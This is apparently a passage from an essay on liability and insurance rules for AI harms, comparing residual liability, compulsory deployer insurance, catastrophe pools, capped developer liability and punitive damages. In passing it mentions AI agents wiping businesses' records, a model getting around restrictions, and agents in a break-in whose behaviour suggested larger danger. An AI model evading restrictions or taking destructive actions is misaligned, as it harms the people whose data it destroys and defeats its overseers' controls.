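*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) compares liability rules for harm that buyers of products such as guns and lawnmowers cause to third parties. If buyers can pay in full, making only them liable works best, because they take care and demand safe products. If they can't, the best strict liability rule is *residual liability*, where the buyer pays as much as possible and the manufacturer pays the rest. In the freight case, the broker would pay the shop $200,000 and the developer would pay it $800,000.

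The proof assumes that manufacturers compete and can always pay, that buyers can see how safe a product is, and that lawsuits cost nothing. It also assumes that buyers have equal wealth and are equally likely to cause harm. The rule can do damage if buyers differ in wealth or in how likely they are to cause harm.

In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine out of a hundred buyers cause no harm and value the product at $12.99. The other causes $300 of harm that it can't pay for, and values the product at $310.01. Everyone should buy, since each buyer's benefit exceeds the full cost. But residual liability adds the average harm of $3 per buyer to the price, and the safe buyers won't pay $13. The price then rises to $310, which only the harmful buyer will pay. For every hundred potential buyers, the rule reduces the net benefit from $296.02 to one cent.

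AI developers could avoid some of this by charging less to customers who show proof of insurance. A customer with $1 million of insurance would leave almost no damages unpaid after an ordinary accident. Hay and Spier find that residual liability works well when manufacturers can tell solvent customers from insolvent ones.

The alternatives are to let victims sue the developer directly or to make deployers buy insurance. The table compares them using the earlier example, in which alignment work costs $2 million and prevents $4 million of harm, and oversight costs each deployer $1,800 and prevents $3,000 of harm. Each deployer has $200,000, recovers 15% of what it pays, and notices a fifth of its remaining savings. Victims who have to prove a case against the developer win one time in ten. Insurers cap their total payments for one flaw at $250 million.

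| Remedy | Developer's gain from alignment work | Deployer's gain from oversight | Victims recover, separate accidents | Victims recover, $1 billion shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $256,000 | $510 | 20% | 20% |
| Direct claims for the shortfall | $576,000 | $510 | 28% on average | 28% on average |
| Compulsory $1 million cover | $1.28 million | $2,550 if the insurer checks | 100% | 45% |
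| Residual liability | $3.46 million | $510 | 100% | 100% if the developer can pay $800 million |
| Residual liability and compulsory cover | $1.28 million | $2,550 if the insurer checks | 100% | 100% if the developer can pay $550 million |

Residual liability gives the developer a strong incentive to take care because these deployers have so few assets. Hay and Spier acknowledge that it doesn't improve the deployers' own care. Compulsory insurance can, but only if premiums depend on that care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that required insurance tends to strengthen incentives to take care when insurers can observe it and weaken them when they can't. If the insurer can't tell whether the broker uses an approval step, a fully insured broker has no financial reason to pay for one.

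Combining the two remedies protects victims best. But because insured deployers leave no shortfall, it also reduces the developer's gain for ordinary accidents to $1.28 million, and recourse has to make up the difference. If insurers could recover 55% from the developer whenever the deployer had used oversight, the developer's gain would be $2.56 million, and both sides would take care. Residual liability would then matter mainly for shared failures, where it gives the developer a reason to test an update before sending it to a thousand businesses at once.

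### Pools for catastrophes

A catastrophe could cause more harm than even the developer can pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes holding the leading AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damages. For example, if one model caused $30 billion of harm and its developer could raise only $20 billion, five rivals sharing the remaining $10 billion equally would each owe $2 billion.

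Friedman hopes that this would lead the firms to monitor each other. A developer that might owe $2 billion for a rival's mistake has a reason to care how the rival tests its models. But rivals guard that information closely, and without a right to inspect, a careful developer would end up paying for the mistakes of careless rivals.

A *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, could obtain that right as a condition of membership. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, which Trout hopes would push them to form a mutual. A subsidiary that insures only its parent wouldn't satisfy the requirement, because it would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium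 of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the ordinary market to fail for cover much above $500 million, so the government might have to threaten to make insurers provide it together.

Catastrophe bonds could add some money. Investors put up cash in advance and earn high interest, but lose some or all of the cash if a defined disaster occurs. The money is there when victims need it, but the bonds are an expensive way to provide it. According to Trout and colleagues, such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

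Above these layers, the government could promise to pay, as in the American nuclear system. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions why the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, doesn't clearly produce a public good. Trout and colleagues reply that governments will end up helping after a disaster anyway, so they should charge for the promise and attach safety requirements to it. That is a good argument for charging developers, but charging them too little would subsidize risky models.

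### Can the developers pay?

Trout considered whether developers could pay a $20 billion liability, about the most he thought insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many start-ups probably couldn't. At the time, Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion.

Those figures are badly out of date. Investors have since valued Anthropic far more highly, and both its revenue and OpenAI's have grown rapidly. A $20 billion bill would hurt either company but is now much less likely to bankrupt it.

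A company's market value isn't cash, however. A developer that had just caused a disaster would have to sell shares or borrow while investors wondered whether its model might cause another. And some catastrophes could cost more than any company is worth.

Even before these companies grew so large, Trout had come to think that judgment-proofness mattered less than he once believed. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He now puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits rivals who didn't pay for it. On this view, the main reason to insure a leading developer is to have an insurer inspect it.

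Small fine-tuners are still judgment-proof. A firm with $500,000 can sell a tuned model to a thousand freight brokers and cause the same $1 billion in losses as a large developer. It should be required to carry insurance before selling models for agents that can change other people's records.

Publishers of open-weight models can't recover the expected cost of accidents through the price, as Hay and Spier's result requires, because the models are free. A company like Meta could still pay for accidents involving a model it had given away, but a university laboratory couldn't. Full residual liability might therefore stop responsible publishers from releasing such models while having little effect on publishers with no assets to lose.

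It may be better to require more insurance from a deployer when there is no solvent developer it could recover damages from. An accountant who runs a free model for clients would then pay a higher premium if the model were riskier.

### Trout's capped developer liability

Trout (2024) proposes making the developer, rather than the deployer, strictly and exclusively liable to outsiders for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes too large for a deployer to absorb or insure.

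Trout gives several reasons for capping liability. A developer's wealth already limits what it can pay, so a cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would improve on the current situation. Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. He also thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers less active but not more careful.

A legislature can limit the required insurance without limiting liability, which is the best reply to the point about premiums. An insurer that sells a $2 billion policy owes at most $2 billion, whether the developer owes $10 billion or $500 billion.

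Trout's claim about care is also doubtful. Suppose a $3 billion precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $10 billion of expected harm. But if liability is capped at $200 billion, the precaution saves the developer only $2 billion in expected liability, so the developer skips it. A developer that could raise $500 billion and had no cap would save $5 billion, so it would take the precaution. The growth of the leading developers has therefore weakened the case for the cap, which was once far above what they could pay but may now be below it.

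Less activity might also be desirable. Trout's later work suggests that competition leads developers to release models faster and more widely than is good for society.

Exclusive liability can also lead victims to sue the wrong party. If the threshold were $500 million, victims of a shared failure might sue their deployers in January and learn in June that total losses had passed it and they should have sued the developer. Letting deployers' insurers pay first and then bill the developer would avoid this. The developer should also have recourse against a deployer that, say, gave an agent control of a power station without any approval step.

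### Weil's punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the largest risks require damages far above the harm in any single case. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he argues that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to stop it from getting bigger. A disaster that kills two million people costs the company no more than one that kills a million. A statutory cap would have the same effect at a lower level of harm.

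In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to "pull forward" this missing liability through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A court would impose them when a smaller accident revealed the risk of an uninsurable one. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for AI companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

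Suppose a fault in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe for which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the fault also has a 5% chance of first causing a $50 million accident, the court would need to add $20 billion in punitive damages to the award for that accident, since 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion. The developer would then have a reason to fix the fault before either event occurred.

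Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such awards might be unconstitutional. In the example, the punitive damages are 400 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more would be acceptable. He also expects courts to estimate the risk poorly. If one court put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the first would award $200 billion and the second $2 billion. Developers might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety.

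The strongest reply to Weil's argument about bankruptcy is that bankruptcy limits punitive damages too. A $20 billion award means little to a developer worth $1 billion. Weil would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, but several American states don't let insurers cover punitive damages. His proposal fits the largest developers better now than it did in 2024, because they could pay a $20 billion award.

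### Harms that never reach a court

If a catastrophe kills everyone or destroys the courts, no one can collect damages, and a government guarantee is worthless. Any financial incentive to prevent the catastrophe has to come beforehand. Weil's punitive damages provide one only if a smaller accident happens first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he concedes that liability does not work well for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce such an accident.

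Trout would instead charge developers a fee before each large training run. The government would survey experts, including the developers, about the risk and reward them with a scoring method designed to encourage honest answers. If their estimate implied a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. The fee doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue, but nobody could check the estimate against a record of past disasters. Trout suggests basing the fee on the computing power used. If it depended only on that, a developer couldn't lower the fee by making a model of the same size safer.

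Victims who survive may be unable to trace the agent that harmed them. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau also compensates people hit by unidentified drivers, and a fund paid for by developers could do the same for people harmed by untraceable AI agents. A flat fee would give developers no reason to make their agents easier to trace, so those whose agents carry a verifiable identity should pay less.

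A near miss may give no one a claim for damages. If a power cut stops an agent just before it wipes a thousand shops' records, the shops have no losses to sue over. Weil's proposal wouldn't cover this case because it requires some compensable harm. It better fits incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the immediate losses were limited but the agents' behavior suggested a larger danger.

Punitive damages could also encourage developers to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. A developer might block the one deletion command that had caused accidents but leave the model just as likely to get around restrictions. Courts could reduce this incentive by awarding large punitive damages only where the best way to prevent the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

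Reporting rules are more useful than liability for near misses, which harm nobody. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer embarrassing near misses, and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. An insurer that learned about the power cut could raise the developer's premium or insist on a fix before renewing the policy, without waiting for a thousand shops to lose their records.
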